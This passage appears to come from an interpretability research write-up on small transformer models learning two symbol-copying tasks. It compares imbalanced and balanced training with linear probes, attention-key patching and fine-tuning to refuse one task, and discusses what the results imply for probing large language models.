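All 100 models with the imbalanced start learned both tasks, reaching at least 90% accuracy on new prompts. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models did so, while many of the rest memorised their training prompts. Among the successful models, a linear probe at the query position, where the model gives its answer, could clearly identify the task in the later layers of the imbalanced models. It could not do so in the balanced ones, even though they performed both tasks almost perfectly.

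The balanced models probably hold the task information elsewhere. Bruijns and colleagues ran these models on prompts whose examples showed the wrong task, then replaced parts of the second attention block with those from a run whose examples showed the right task. Replacing only the keys, the vectors that determine how strongly a head attends to each token, recovered over 99% of the lost accuracy on both tasks. Attention could therefore select the first or last symbol of the string using information held at the symbols themselves, then copy that symbol to the query position. Since the symbols are random, the copied symbol alone does not reveal which task the model performed. To identify the task, a probe would have to compare the copied symbol with the whole string, which a linear probe cannot do. A probe on the symbols of the string might have found the task, so the result shows a lack of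 linear separability at one position, not in the whole network.

Han and colleagues describe another model that may have succeeded without separating its tasks. It learned several kinds of regression that it could solve with much the same procedure, and its states for them overlapped heavily. However, their appendix reports clear separation for a mixture of regression types, so this evidence is doubtful.

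In the imbalanced models, the two copying tasks relied on different components. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention block with its average, accuracy fell to 2% for copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% for copying the last. In the balanced models, the same change reduced accuracy to 52% and 43%, respectively.

This difference affected how the models responded when they were later fine-tuned to refuse one of the two tasks and continue doing the other. The imbalanced models learned this with few mistaken refusals. The balanced models at first also refused many prompts for the permitted task, although they later recovered. Across a range of training settings, models with more specialised components, including the rare balanced models that developed them, made fewer mistaken refusals. This suggests that separate components make selective fine-tuning easier,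 but it does not show that a linearly readable task state is the cause.

Keeping one task at 85% of the prompts throughout training also led all five models in each test to learn both tasks, and it reduced mistaken refusals. Some tasks are far more common than others in ordinary text, so the pretraining of a large language model may resemble the imbalanced condition more than the balanced one. Pretraining also involves many more tasks, and instructions that often name the task directly. The probe's failure on balanced copying models is therefore not a reason to expect a probe to fail at the end of an instruction in a large language model.
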